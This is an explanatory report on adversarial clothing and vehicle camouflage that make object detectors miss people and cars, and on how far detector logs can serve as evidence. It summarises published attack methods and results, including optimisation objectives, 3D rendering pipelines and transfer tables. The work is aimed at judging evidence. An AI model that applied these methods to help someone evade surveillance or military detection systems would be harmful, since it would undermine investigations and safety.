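# Relying on AI Detection as Evidence When Evasion Is Known to Work

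## What a detector reports, and when a report is evidence

An object detector is a computer vision model that finds things of chosen kinds, such as people, cars or buildings, in images and video. It draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class ("car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Police use detectors to search footage for a suspect and to pick out cars to stop, and armed forces use them to find vehicles to attack. Whoever acts on the output has to decide how much to trust it, often without having watched the scene.

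That decision is harder now that people can change a detector's output without hiding anything from a bystander. An adversarial pattern is a patch, textile or paint scheme optimised to make a model err. It can keep a detector from recording a person in plain view, and the stripes on some Russian military trucks may be an attempt to do the same thing. How often such patterns work outside a laboratory is an open question, and judging the answers requires knowing what a detector's output consists of.

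### From image to log entry

When a detector processes a street-camera frame containing one parked car, its neural network turns the pixel values into a long list of candidate boxes. The list would be just as long for an empty street or a traffic jam. *YOLO-CIANNA* (2024) describes a detector for galaxies in radio-telescope data whose raw output has the same size whatever the input contains, and most of the boxes lie on background and have low scores. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) puts the usual number of candidates in the thousands per image, with much overlap between them.

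Besides its position and size, each candidate has an objectness score, which is the model's estimate that the box contains an object of any sort, and a probability for each class. The runway paper defines confidence as a product:

confidence = objectness × class probability

A box with an objectness of 0.90 and a probability of 0.80 for "car" gets a confidence of 0.72, the product of the two. Some detectors work in two stages instead. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes one that proposes between a thousand and a million boxes, keeps those with the best objectness scores and only then assigns classes.

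Two filters shorten the list. One, called non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates, because the detector draws many boxes around a single car. It measures how much two boxes overlap by their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. In the classical procedure, as *FeatureNMS* (2020) describes it, the software sorts the boxes by confidence, accepts the highest, and then goes down the list, discarding any box whose IoU with an accepted one reaches a set limit, commonly 0.5. Where two people stand close together, the software may discard the second person's box as a duplicate of the first person's.

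The other filter is the operating threshold, the confidence score below which a system discards a box without logging it. *MetaDetect* (2020) places it before the removal of duplicates and the runway paper places it after, but the order doesn't change the result, because a box is removed as a duplicate only when another has a higher score. The result does depend on the threshold someone chooses. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), a paper on detectors for driving, calls it a configuration parameter, and according to *YOLO-CIANNA*, developers usually set it to whatever value gives the best result on test images whose contents they already know. A street at night may look nothing like those images. The parked car, at 0.72, enters the log with a threshold of 0.25 but not with a threshold of 0.75.

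Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) note in their survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, that a detection may set off an alert or start a recording. The logging software often adds its own conditions. The system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) stores a number-plate reading only if its confidence exceeds 0.4 and the text fits the Romanian plate format. Once it has at least three such readings, it chooses the final text by a weighted vote. It would not store a reading of a foreign plate in another format, however sharp the image.

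### Footage and log are separate records

For his project noRecognition, the cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen generates patterns meant to defeat detection software. According to TechSpot, a person or car covered in such a pattern still appears in the footage, but the software may not flag it. Swearingen says a Toyota wrapped in one of his patterns proved this at Def Con, a security conference.

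Investigators mostly search the log. Flock Safety, which runs a very large network of roadside cameras for American police, extracts from each image the plate, make, colour, body type and details such as damage or bumper stickers, according to a ZDNET article that beSpacific reposted. The images and data go to a cloud system, where officers search them and get alerts about wanted plates. If the software extracted nothing from a passing car, no such search will return it, and somebody would have to look through the images to find it.

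Whether any images exist depends on the installation. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet* found 30 days of archived video on some of Flock's Condor cameras, which record and follow people, whereas many other Flock cameras only capture plates as cars drive by. If a detection triggers the recording, a miss can leave neither footage nor a log entry. The UK government's *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026), the rules for police plate readers, partly address this problem. If a camera can record vehicles whose plates the system failed to identify, it must make an entry for them too. Police systems must also keep a picture of the plate beside the text so that an officer can compare the two. But the system presumably still has to detect a vehicle to make an entry for it.

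Flock also keeps footage for a limited time, and it has cut its default retention from 30 days to one week in some places, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). The change addresses a legitimate privacy complaint, but an investigator who first doubts the log on the tenth day may have no footage left to check it against.

### What the later stages inherit

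Detection is often the first link in a chain. A plate reader needs a picture of the plate, a face matcher needs a picture of the face, and a tracker, which joins sightings of one object across frames, needs boxes to join. Mobeen (2026), in *Real-Time Automatic License Plate Recognition*, built a plate-reading chain from freely available parts and documented each step:

1. A detector finds vehicles in the frame.
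2. A tracker links each vehicle's boxes from one frame to the next.
3. A second detector searches the cropped picture of the vehicle for a plate, and the software accepts the plate only if its box lies wholly inside the vehicle's box.
4. A text reader works on the cropped plate.
5. After the event, the software fills gaps in each vehicle's path.

If the first detector misses a vehicle, it produces no crop, so the text reader gets nothing, even if the plate is perfectly legible. *PatrolVision* (2025) likewise treats reading accuracy as dependent on plate detection. *BLPR* (2026) notes that some systems instead use a single model to go from the whole image to the text. A tracker can also fail in its own ways. Dela Cruz and colleagues distinguish missed detections, which can suppress an alarm, from a corrupted tracker, which can attach one person's path to another or maintain a false path.

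The chain can also add things that no camera recorded. In 3,599 frames of traffic video, Mobeen's system logged 2,247 detections under 45 vehicle identities. The last step added 2,289 more by drawing straight lines between known positions, so just over half of the rows in the finished data set are estimates of where a car probably was. Mobeen marks these rows with zeros in the plate fields, without which a reader could mistake them for sightings. The software also corrects the plate text. Where the British format calls for a letter and the plate reader returned a 4, the software writes an A. This rule fixes many errors, but it also makes wrong readings fit the expected format.

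The reader's average confidence in that test was 0.414, its highest was 0.982, and the score for a single car swung from frame to frame. Mobeen considers this too low for fully automated law enforcement, which he thinks needs confidence above 0.95. His system is small, and its results don't show how accurate a commercial one would be. Better readers still make errors. The one in *An Embedded Real-Time License Plate Recognition System for Complex Traffic Scenes* (2026) got 97.42% of characters right on its test data but only 87.88% of whole plates, since one wrong character makes the whole plate wrong. Its developers replace any doubtful character with a blank, which is better for evidence because the officer can see which character is in doubt.

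### Counting the errors

A miss occurs when an object is in view and the system reports nothing. A false detection is a report of an object that is not there. A wrong label means the system found the object but gave it the wrong class. Silence is the absence of any report, and the log looks the same whether the street was empty or the system missed a car.

To count errors, testers need images in which people have marked every object by hand. They also need a rule for what counts as finding one. Under the common rule, which *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* (2023) sets out, a detection is correct if it has the right class, if its box overlaps the marked object with an IoU of at least 0.5, and if no other such box on that object has a higher confidence. Recall is then the share of the objects present that the system found. Precision is the share of its reports that were correct. Suppose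 that a test set contains 100 cars, and that testers run one detector at three thresholds (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Operating threshold | Cars found | Misses | False detections | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 98 | 2 | 20 | 98% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 95 | 5 | 2 | 95% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 100% |

In the middle row, recall is 95 out of 100 and precision is 95 out of 97. Lowering the threshold finds three more cars but adds 18 false boxes.

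Average precision (AP) combines all such rows into one score from 0 to 100. Testers lower the threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve. Researchers like AP because they don't have to choose a threshold. But a system in service runs at one threshold, and the number of cars it misses there can't be read from its AP. The table also has no count of empty places that the detector correctly left alone, because an image has no natural number of those, so testers have to report false detections per image or per hour of video instead.

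A confidence score can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated. *Do We Still Need Non-Maximum Suppression?* calls a detector calibrated if the score always equals the chance that the detection is correct, so that nine in ten boxes with a score of 0.9 are right. Someone has to check this against marked images, and the result may not hold for a different camera. Mobeen could not calculate precision or recall for his traffic video because nobody had marked the cars in it. Footage from most cameras in daily use is also unmarked, so no one knows the precision or recall of the detectors running on it.

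### Why a change of texture can move the score

A detector calculates its scores from pixel values through many layers of weighted sums. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labelled examples. Training doesn't require the scores to depend on a car's shape, and they can also depend on colours and repeated textures that happened to appear with cars in the training images.

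Small changes can therefore add up. In a much simplified detector, the sigmoid function converts a single weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. A sum of about 0.94 gives the parked car its score of 0.72. If a new texture alters 10,000 pixels and each change lowers the sum by 0.0003, the sum falls by 3 and the score drops to about 0.11. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector no longer logs the car. A person still sees the outline, the wheels and the car's place on the road, remembers seeing it a moment ago, and concludes that it has an odd paint job.

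An arbitrary texture rarely has this effect, because some of its pixels raise the sum and others lower it. The attacker has to find a texture whose pixels move the sum in the same direction. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate which change to each pixel lowers the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and has to either try patterns and watch the output or develop them on a different model. Swearingen's program tests a pattern against detection software, adjusts it if the software still identifies the object, and tests again. TechSpot reports that, by his own count, he has run about 31 million tests.

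A pattern that fools a detector on a computer may well fail on the street, and a pattern fitted to one model may fail on the next. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, warns that wearers have no reason to trust such clothing without serious testing, and that a new version of the software may undo its effect. The warning applies equally to people who rely on the detector, because a test showing that last year's version resisted a pattern is weak evidence about this year's.

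### Four claims that an output may have to support

A box that scores above the detector's threshold most directly supports the claim that something was there, and a person can check that claim within seconds if the footage survives.

The lack of a detection is evidence that nothing was there only if the camera was working and pointing the right way, and the detector had high recall for that distance, light and kind of object. If somebody had a motive to hide, recall measured on ordinary cars and pedestrians is the wrong figure, because adversarial patterns are designed to lower recall.

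A claim that the detected object was of a certain kind rests on the class the detector assigned or on a description that the software matched. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports police searches such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". A correct match shows that a man of that description passed the camera, but several men may fit it.

A detector alone cannot support the claim "It was this individual." That also takes a plate, a face, or a chain of sightings that leads back to a plate or face. Every detection in that chain can be right and the identity still wrong. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes an account of how officers enter partial plates into their lists of wanted cars and want an alert if any of the characters match. In the speaker's example, a search for 34 DTM brings up a car with the plate 34 10 DTM. The car and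 its plate were both there, but only an officer who compares the plate with the search text will know that it is a different car.

A report is evidence for any of these claims if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is. If a detector reports a car in 95 of 100 images that contain one and in 5 of 100 images that don't, the likelihood ratio for "a car was here" is 95 to 5, or 19.

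Evasion changes the numbers that go into that ratio, so the report first covers attacks that use patterns to hide people or camouflage to hide vehicles, then those that create false objects or wrong labels. It next covers defences, with and without a mathematical guarantee, and ways to test a system already in service. Readers need those results to judge how much weight to give a detection, or the lack of one, and when it needs corroboration, meaning further evidence that does not derive from the detector's output. Police rules, courts and the law of targeting each have their own requirements for corroboration.

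## How adversarial patterns hide people

A hiding attack causes a detector to miss a person. Since 2019, researchers have done this with patterns on a cardboard square, T-shirts, dresses and whole outfits. They made nearly all of these patterns in much the same way, by keeping the detector's weights fixed and adjusting the pattern's pixels until the scores for "person" fell below the threshold.

### What the optimiser minimises

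Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, state the problem in a form that fits most of the later work:

minimise over P: E[ Σᵢ max(Sᵢ + 1, 0)² ] + γ · TV(P)

- P is the pattern, a grid of coloured pixels. The optimiser may change nothing else.
- I is a photograph of people, drawn at random from a collection of 10,000.
- θ is a random draw of brightness, contrast, rotation, position and slant.
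- Sᵢ is the raw score that the detector gives to candidate box i after software has altered P according to θ and pasted it over every person in I. A positive score means a person is there and a negative one means nobody is. The sigmoid in the simplified detector above would turn such a score into a confidence.
- Σᵢ adds up the contributions of all candidate boxes, and E averages the result over the photographs I and the draws θ.
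- TV(P), the total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. It is high for a speckled pattern and low for a smooth one.
- γ is a small number that sets how much smoothness counts.

A box with a raw score of 2 adds (2 + 1)² = 9 to the total that the optimiser minimises, a box at −0.5 adds 0.25, and a box at −3 adds nothing. The optimiser therefore pushes down hardest on the scores of the boxes most likely to reach the log. The pattern has to suppress all of these boxes because hundreds or thousands of candidates overlap one person. If it suppressed only the highest-scoring box, non-maximum suppression would keep the next highest and the log would still show a person.

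To find the pattern, software repeatedly pastes the current version onto a batch of photographs, runs the detector, calculates how each pixel's color should change to lower the total, and changes it slightly. The calculation requires access to the model's internals, so this is a white-box attack. The smoothness term prevents a noisy pattern. Wu and colleagues also use it because their software shrinks the pattern to fit each person, and some pixels would otherwise rarely be adjusted.

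### Why averaging matters outdoors

Without averaging, the optimiser tunes the print's thousands of small effects on the score to one exact image. When the wearer turns or a cloud passes, each camera pixel records a different part of the print at a different brightness, and those effects start to cancel. Averaging over θ, a method called expectation over transformation, removes the reward for any detail that works in only one position. The remaining features lower the score in most of the positions and lighting conditions the software tried, so they may also work outdoors.

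Making a pattern with random changes prepares it only for the kinds of variation that were included. The measured benefit also varies. Wu and colleagues printed one pattern made with random changes and one made without them. The first lowered the detector's average precision (AP) further, but its advantage shrank when they counted how often the detector missed the person. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which designs clothing to hide people from drone cameras, reports a larger effect. In simulation, its pattern hid a person from one detector in 93.02% of cases when training had varied the person's size in the image, and in 58.96% when it had not.

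Printing also introduces colour errors. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed 960 colour samples and fitted a formula to predict how each screen colour will come out on cloth. The camera's effects are harder to account for. Wu and colleagues put small paper patches on printed photographs of people, and these "paper dolls" evaded detection only slightly more often than people holding full-size posters. Because the paper prints were very faithful, the researchers attributed most of the drop in effectiveness from digital tests to the physical world to the camera's processing, pixelation and compression.

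### From a cardboard square to a printed shirt

Purely digital attacks, in which the attacker edits the image itself, can almost completely defeat a detector. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes one that cut a YOLO detector's mean average precision from 65.70 to 0.02, using a patch that need not touch any of the objects it hides.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, applied the idea to people in front of a camera. At KU Leuven in Belgium, they made a patch about 40 cm square, held in front of the body, to fool YOLOv2, a detector that predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. They tried lowering the objectness score, the class probability, and the product of the two. One pattern that lowered the product came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector mislabeled the person because its "teddy bear" score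 exceeded its "person" score. Lowering objectness alone worked best. With the patch pasted into test photographs of pedestrians, recall fell from 100% to 26.46% at a threshold of 0.4, while a patch of random noise left it at 87.14%.

The 100% covers only the people YOLOv2 detected in the untouched photographs, because the detector's own boxes served as the answer key. Anyone it missed there was never counted. For the physical test, the researchers filmed people holding the printed patch and judged that it worked quite well, but they gave no count. They also found that the patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, where transfer means that a pattern made against one model also works on another.

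A pattern designed for stiff cardboard works less well on cloth, which creases. When Xu and colleagues printed the Leuven design on a T-shirt, it hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of video frames. They then filmed a person moving in a checkerboard shirt, measured how the squares shifted between frames, and included those distortions in the averaging used to design a new pattern. The new shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of frames when they pasted it in digitally and in 57% when someone wore it. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 61% and 47%.

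The results by condition are more useful to an investigator than the averages. The shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors. It worked well up to about 20 degrees off the camera's axis and 4 metres away. It lost much of its effect at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer clearly resolve the pattern. It hid a seated wearer in 32% of frames. A shirt made to fool one of the two detectors fooled the other in only 10% to 13% of frames, even in digital tests. All these figures use a confidence threshold of 0.7, so a wearer whose score dropped from 0.95 to 0.6 counts as hidden, although a system with a threshold of 0.25 would still record a detection.

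Wu and colleagues made sweatshirts too, and photographed them at ten locations from the front and the back. YOLOv2 drew no box around the wearer in about half the photographs of the best designs, but the designs did not transfer well to other detectors. Transfer was much better in digital tests, where the pattern made for YOLOv2 was pasted into images. It cut that detector's AP from 63.6 to 10.7 and a Faster R-CNN model's from 82.2 to 21.5. Part of the drop comes simply from covering the torso, since a plain grey rectangle in the same place lowered the two detectors' AP to 48.0 and 50.0. But the YOLOv2 pattern performed poorly when the researchers held it upside down, so the details of the design matter as well.

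Adding cloth distortions such as creases to the optimisation made the patterns of Xu and colleagues much more effective, but it made those of Wu and colleagues worse, on both posters and shirts. This may be because Xu and colleagues measured their distortions on a real shirt, while Wu and colleagues generated theirs at random. Wu and colleagues instead think the extra variation made the optimisation too hard. Neither experiment tests which explanation is right.

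### Covering more than the front

When someone wearing a single patch on the chest turns, the camera sees little of the patch, and a camera off to one side may see only half of it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, designed a repeating texture, AdvTexture, so that any piece cut from it would hide the wearer from a person detector. They first trained a small network to generate texture of any size, then searched for the best repeating unit. In that search, they treated the unit's left edge as joined to its right and its top to its bottom, so that pieces cut across a join would work too.

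In digital tests, a random cut from this texture lowered YOLOv2's AP from 100 to 36.2, again counting the detector's own boxes as correct. The Leuven patch lowered it slightly further, to 35.2, in its intended position, but cuts from a sheet tiled with the patch lowered it only to 82.7. For the physical test, three people turned slowly in a circle 2 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors. The researchers averaged the success rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, which is a stricter test of the attack than a single high threshold. Against YOLOv2, the success rate was 89.3% for a dress, 77.1% for a T-shirt, 28.7% for a skirt and 9.2% for clothing with random colours. Textures used against Faster R-CNN and the closely related Mask R-CNN had success rates of 93.0% and 85.5%.

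The success rate was close to 100% from the front and back, but lower from the side, where less of the fabric is visible. It also fell with distance. The researchers say the pattern does not transfer very well from one detector to another.

### Patterns that pass for ordinary clothes

The patterns described so far are conspicuous, and a guard may notice what a detector misses. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) reviews attempts to make them less noticeable. It describes a 2021 method in which the optimiser changes the input to a pretrained image generator instead of editing the patch's pixels directly, so the patch resembles something the generator would normally produce.

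*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which uses a newer kind of image generator, surveyed people on whether patches looked natural. The share of favourable votes was 2.63% for the Leuven patch, 14.03% for the 2021 patch, 69.29% for the paper's own and 99.99% for a real image. Such scores are hard to compare between papers because their methods differ. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), for example, had 40 people rate patches from 1 to 7 and then rescaled the averages. A natural-looking patch can also make an odd garment, since a dog's head suits the front of a T-shirt but looks strange repeated all over it.

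Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, based their pattern, AdvCaT, on pixelated camouflage because people already wear it. The pattern uses a few fixed colours, each with a set of control points. Each pixel mostly takes the colour of the nearest point, and the optimiser moves the points. Software renders a 3D model of a person wearing the pattern from many angles under different lights and feeds the pictures to the detector. It picks the angles with the highest detection scores more often, so that training concentrates on the views where the pattern hides the person least well.

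Clothes are harder to model than a rigid object. A shirt is sewn from flat pieces, and two points that touch at a seam may be far apart on the uncut fabric. If software stretches the flat layout to imitate movement, parts of the back appear on the sleeves. The researchers therefore use two maps of the shirt, one with true distances for printing and cutting, and one that keeps neighbouring points together for simulating movement. They report high success rates for printed T-shirts and trousers against several detectors, including Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and volunteers rated the clothes nearly as natural as everyday ones.

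Making an adversarial pattern look natural should weaken its ability to fool detectors, because an optimiser limited to camouflage patterns can't find a better one than an optimiser that can choose any pattern, including camouflage. In practice neither search finds the best possible pattern, so an improved method can produce patterns that are both more natural and stronger. The patches in *Diffusion to Confusion* were also stronger than the earlier approach on every detector tested. Yan and colleagues manage the trade-off by adding a weighted term to their objective that rewards military colours and moderate contrast. The pattern's colour similarity to its surroundings was 75.32% with that term and 64.22% without it. They give no success rate for the version without the term, so its effect on strength is unknown, and the similarity was calculated without human observers.

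### Newer detectors and moving wearers

YOLOv2 dates from 2017, so fooling it is weak evidence that a pattern would fool a system bought today. Yan and colleagues tested their pattern and several older ones on eight detectors, including YOLOv8 (2023) and YOLOv9 (2024), using simulated people in many poses. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the detector missed the person at a threshold of 0.5. Any "person" box that overlapped the real person with an IoU of at least 0.1 counted as a detection.

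| Detector tested | VFACamou, made for Faster R-CNN | VFACamou, made for YOLOv8 | AdvTexture, made for Faster R-CNN | AdvCaT, made for Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93.0 | 53.7 | 12.1 | 3.6 |
| Mask R-CNN | 95.6 | 78.7 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| RetinaNet | 89.7 | 58.0 | 41.5 | 7.8 |
| FCOS | 95.6 | 68.5 | 19.2 | 6.0 |
| SSD | 78.4 | 57.1 | 37.3 | 31.4 |
| YOLOv3 | 40.3 | 24.6 | 12.1 | 17.7 |
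| YOLOv8 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 39.4 | 15.8 |
| YOLOv9 | 56.3 | 13.6 | 12.2 | 0.1 |

A pattern made to fool one detector doesn't necessarily work better on closely related detectors. The pattern made for YOLOv8 hid people from Mask R-CNN far more often than from YOLOv9, the next version of YOLO. A buyer therefore can't assume that a pattern will fail or succeed against one version because it did so against the previous one. SSD missed people so often with the older patterns that it would probably miss many people in plain clothes too, but Yan and colleagues give no figure for plain clothes.

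The sharp drop in success for AdvTexture and AdvCaT calls for some caution because the testers were promoting a rival design. The results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. When Yan and colleagues counted a person as found only if the detector's box had an IoU of at least 0.5, AdvTexture's success rate against Faster R-CNN rose from 12.1% to 62.2%. In many of those cases, the detector had drawn a "person" box in roughly the right place, but it fit badly. Most papers in this field use the 0.5 rule, so they count such cases as successful attacks. A security log would still contain the box, and an officer who opened the image would find the person beside it or partly inside it.

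Yan and colleagues tested the pattern physically by printing it on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and filming a wearer from a drone. They conclude that it keeps working as pose, angle and distance change, but they publish the rates only as a chart, and one wearer is a small sample.

Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, optimise a shirt, trousers and a hat together over entire simulated walks. Their loss for one walk is a weighted sum over its frames:

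L = Σₜ wₜLₜ, with wₜ = exp(κLₜ) / Σₖ exp(κLₖ)

Here Lₜ is the person's score in frame t, and κ sets how strongly the weights favour high-scoring frames. With κ = 2 and two frames scoring 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets 83% of the weight. The optimiser therefore concentrates on the frames where the wearer is easiest to detect, which it could neglect under a plain average. Zhou and colleagues trained against YOLOv3. They report strong transfer across five detectors and found that printed garments reliably suppressed detection in indoor and outdoor recordings.

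Their simulated camera looked down at 40 to 70 degrees from 4 metres away, while the simulated drone of Yan and colleagues flew at 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal. An ordinary street camera may fall outside both ranges. These results also concern detectors without special protection. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *PBCAT* that retraining can restore much of the lost accuracy. Clothing made for visible light may also do little against a thermal camera.

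### What happens in video

Most of the success rates above are measured per frame, but a person who walks past a camera appears in many frames. Ten seconds of video at 25 frames a second is 250 frames, so if a garment hides its wearer in 90% of them, the detector still draws a box around the wearer in 25. If each frame were an independent trial, a shirt with a 57% success rate would hide its wearer for ten frames in a row only about 0.4% of the time, so an alarm that sounds at the first box would almost certainly go off.

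Misses come in runs because two frames taken a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same pose, angle and light. A wearer who faces the camera throughout may escape detection entirely, while one who turns may be detected in a cluster of frames during the turn. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues also measure the average confidence in each video's worst frames, which better indicates whether a person will appear in the log than the share of frames missed does.

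A tracker can join detections of a person from before and after a run of misses into one path, if the run is shorter than the gap it tolerates. Dela Cruz and colleagues conclude that an attack which works in single frames may have little practical effect if the system recovers the person's identity over time. But a tracker can't start a path without a detection, and some trackers wait for several in a row, so scattered single detections may leave no path. If the gap is too long, the tracker gives the returning person a new identity, and the log counts one visitor as two.

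Some attacks target the tracker, which extends a path by deciding which box in the new frame belongs to which person. If an attack makes it choose wrongly, the recorded path switches from one person to another. This can mislead an investigator in a different way from a missed detection, because every person still has a box in the log. Dela Cruz and colleagues give no success rates for such attacks, so their frequency in practice is an open question.

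## How camouflage hides vehicles

A car is harder to hide than a person's torso. Within a few seconds, a roadside camera may see the same car from the front, side and rear, first small in the distance and then filling much of the frame. One paint scheme has to work in all these views. The panels curve, so each view distorts the pattern differently and light falls on it unevenly. Paint also can't cover the windows or the tyres, and tyres are a strong clue that a car is there. A car is easier to camouflage than a shirt in one respect, because its panels don't crease and software can accurately predict where each spot of paint will appear in an image.

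Researchers use the term "adversarial camouflage" for a pattern that covers most of a vehicle's bodywork. It serves the same purpose as the clothing described above. Designing it usually requires a 3D model of the vehicle.

### From a 3D model to a paint scheme

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, follow the procedure that most recent work shares:

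1. The designer starts with a mesh, which is a surface of small flat polygons in the shape of the car, and a texture, which is a flat image that wraps around the mesh like paint.
2. A program called a renderer draws the car as a camera would see it from a given distance and angle. For each pixel, it works out which point of the texture is visible there and copies that point's colour.
3. Software pastes the drawn car into a street scene from CARLA, a driving simulator.
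4. The detector processes the picture, and a loss function returns a number that is high if the detector found the car.
5. Software traces that number back through the detector to the pixels, and from the pixels through the renderer to the texture. It then changes each visible texture point slightly so that the number falls.
6. The designer repeats the steps with thousands of other views. Liang and colleagues used 20,000 simulated images.

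In symbols:

I(T, φ) = S · R(M, T, φ) + (1 − S) · B

minimise over T: E[ L(F(I(T, φ)), y) ]

- T is the texture, the only thing that the optimiser may change, and M is the mesh.
- φ is the camera's distance and angle, and E averages over the values of φ that the designer chooses.
- R is the renderer, and B is the background picture.
- S is a mask that equals 1 where the car is and 0 elsewhere, so I is the finished picture.
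- F is the detector, y is the correct answer ("car", in this place), and L is the loss.

Step 5 needs a differentiable renderer, which lets software calculate how much each pixel would change if a point on the texture changed. This attack is white-box, like the clothing one.

Liang and colleagues found that the procedure works poorly on distant cars. A distant car covers few pixels, and if each pixel copies one texture point, most points get no correction. For example, if a car door covers 9,000 pixels at 5 metres, it covers about 1,000 at 15 metres, so the correction reaches only scattered points. The researchers' remedy, gradient calibration, gives each uncorrected point the correction of its nearest corrected neighbour within a set radius.

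Views from different angles also pull the same paint in different directions. Suppose that the front view calls for a change of (1, 0) in two texture values and the side view for (−0.8, 0.6). Their average is (0.1, 0.3), and the front view gets almost nothing of what it needs. Liang and colleagues therefore rank the views by loss, start with the one where the camouflage works worst, and remove from each later correction whatever lies along the earlier ones:

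g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂ · g₁ / |g₁|²) g₁

In the example, g₂′ is (0, 0.6) and the new average is (0.5, 0.3). In simulation, YOLOv3's average precision (AP) was 90.2 on the plain car. The basic procedure lowered it to 11.8, the distance correction alone to 3.5, the angle correction alone to 8.6, and both corrections together to 2.2.

### How realistic the renderer has to be

The optimiser learns about the car only from rendered images. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that the renderer's ability to reproduce real scenes largely sets the upper limit on what an attack can achieve.

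Much of the field's work has tried to raise that limit. CAMOU (2018) had no way to calculate corrections through a renderer, so it trained a neural network to imitate one. FCA (2022) used a differentiable renderer to cover the whole car, and DTA (2022) added effects such as shadows. ACTIVE (2023) changed how the pattern wraps around the body to suit more vehicles, and RAUCA (2024) accounted for weather.

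In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that pictures made in a simulator are still too crude. They replace the mesh with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs an object from photographs as a large cloud of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with its own position, shape, opacity and colour. Software adjusts the ellipsoids until the rendered cloud matches the photographs. It can then draw the object from a new angle by projecting each ellipsoid onto the image and blending the overlaps. A mesh has a clean surface with a single colour at each point, which makes the result easy to print, but splatting can start from the actual vehicle, so the reflections and surroundings are closer to those a real camera records.

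Ordinary splatting stores a colour that depends on the viewing direction, which mixes the paint with the light falling on it. An optimiser can then give one door a different pattern for each angle, which no printer can reproduce. Lou and colleagues separate the surface's own colour from its roughness, its metallic quality and the lighting, and let the optimiser change only that colour. They can then relight the car for noon or dusk, while an image generator redraws the background to match.

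They also changed how the optimiser chooses its views. A table holds a difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and the optimiser samples the difficult combinations more often, using the same kind of formula that Zhou and colleagues use to weight the frames of a simulated walk.

All three changes helped in simulation. The average AP over six detectors was 6.8 with the full method, 9.7 without the sampling rule, 10.7 without the redrawn backgrounds and 12.6 without relighting. To compare the method fairly with older ones, the researchers reconstructed the car from CARLA pictures and tested it in CARLA, so these figures don't measure the effect of starting from photographs of a real vehicle.

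Some designers create vehicle camouflage without a 3D model. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) treats camouflage as an image-editing task and restyles the vehicle to match its surroundings, which makes it less conspicuous to people. One limitation, according to the paper, is that this approach leaves out the car's geometry, materials and changes in viewpoint.

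### Results on simulated cars

Liang and colleagues (the 2025 test) and Lou and colleagues (the 2026 test) both made their patterns to fool YOLOv3, then tested them unchanged on other detectors. The table shows the AP for the car with and without camouflage.

| Detector | Plain car, 2025 test | Camouflaged, 2025 test | Plain car, 2026 test | Camouflaged, 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (white-box) | 90.2 | 2.2 | 52.5 | 2.3 |
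| YOLOX | 95.3 | 22.7 | 74.0 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.7 | 14.6 | 57.1 | 2.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.7 | 28.1 | 62.7 | 5.7 |
| DETR (2025), Deformable DETR (2026) | 97.6 | 6.3 | 58.8 | 2.1 |
| PVT | 90.4 | 28.3 | 73.1 | 25.2 |
| GLIP | not tested | not tested | 93.9 | 67.5 |
| DINO | not tested | not tested | 89.9 | 74.2 |

Detectors score much lower on the plain car in the 2026 test, probably because Lou and colleagues used camera angles from ground level to directly overhead, whereas Liang and colleagues stopped at 60 degrees in the 2025 test. These detectors learned from general photographs and do poorly on steep views even without camouflage. In the 2025 test, YOLOv3's AP for the plain car fell from 97.6 at ground level to 45.3 at 60 degrees. A camera on a tall mast may therefore miss many plain cars too, so an investigator shouldn't attribute every miss to camouflage.

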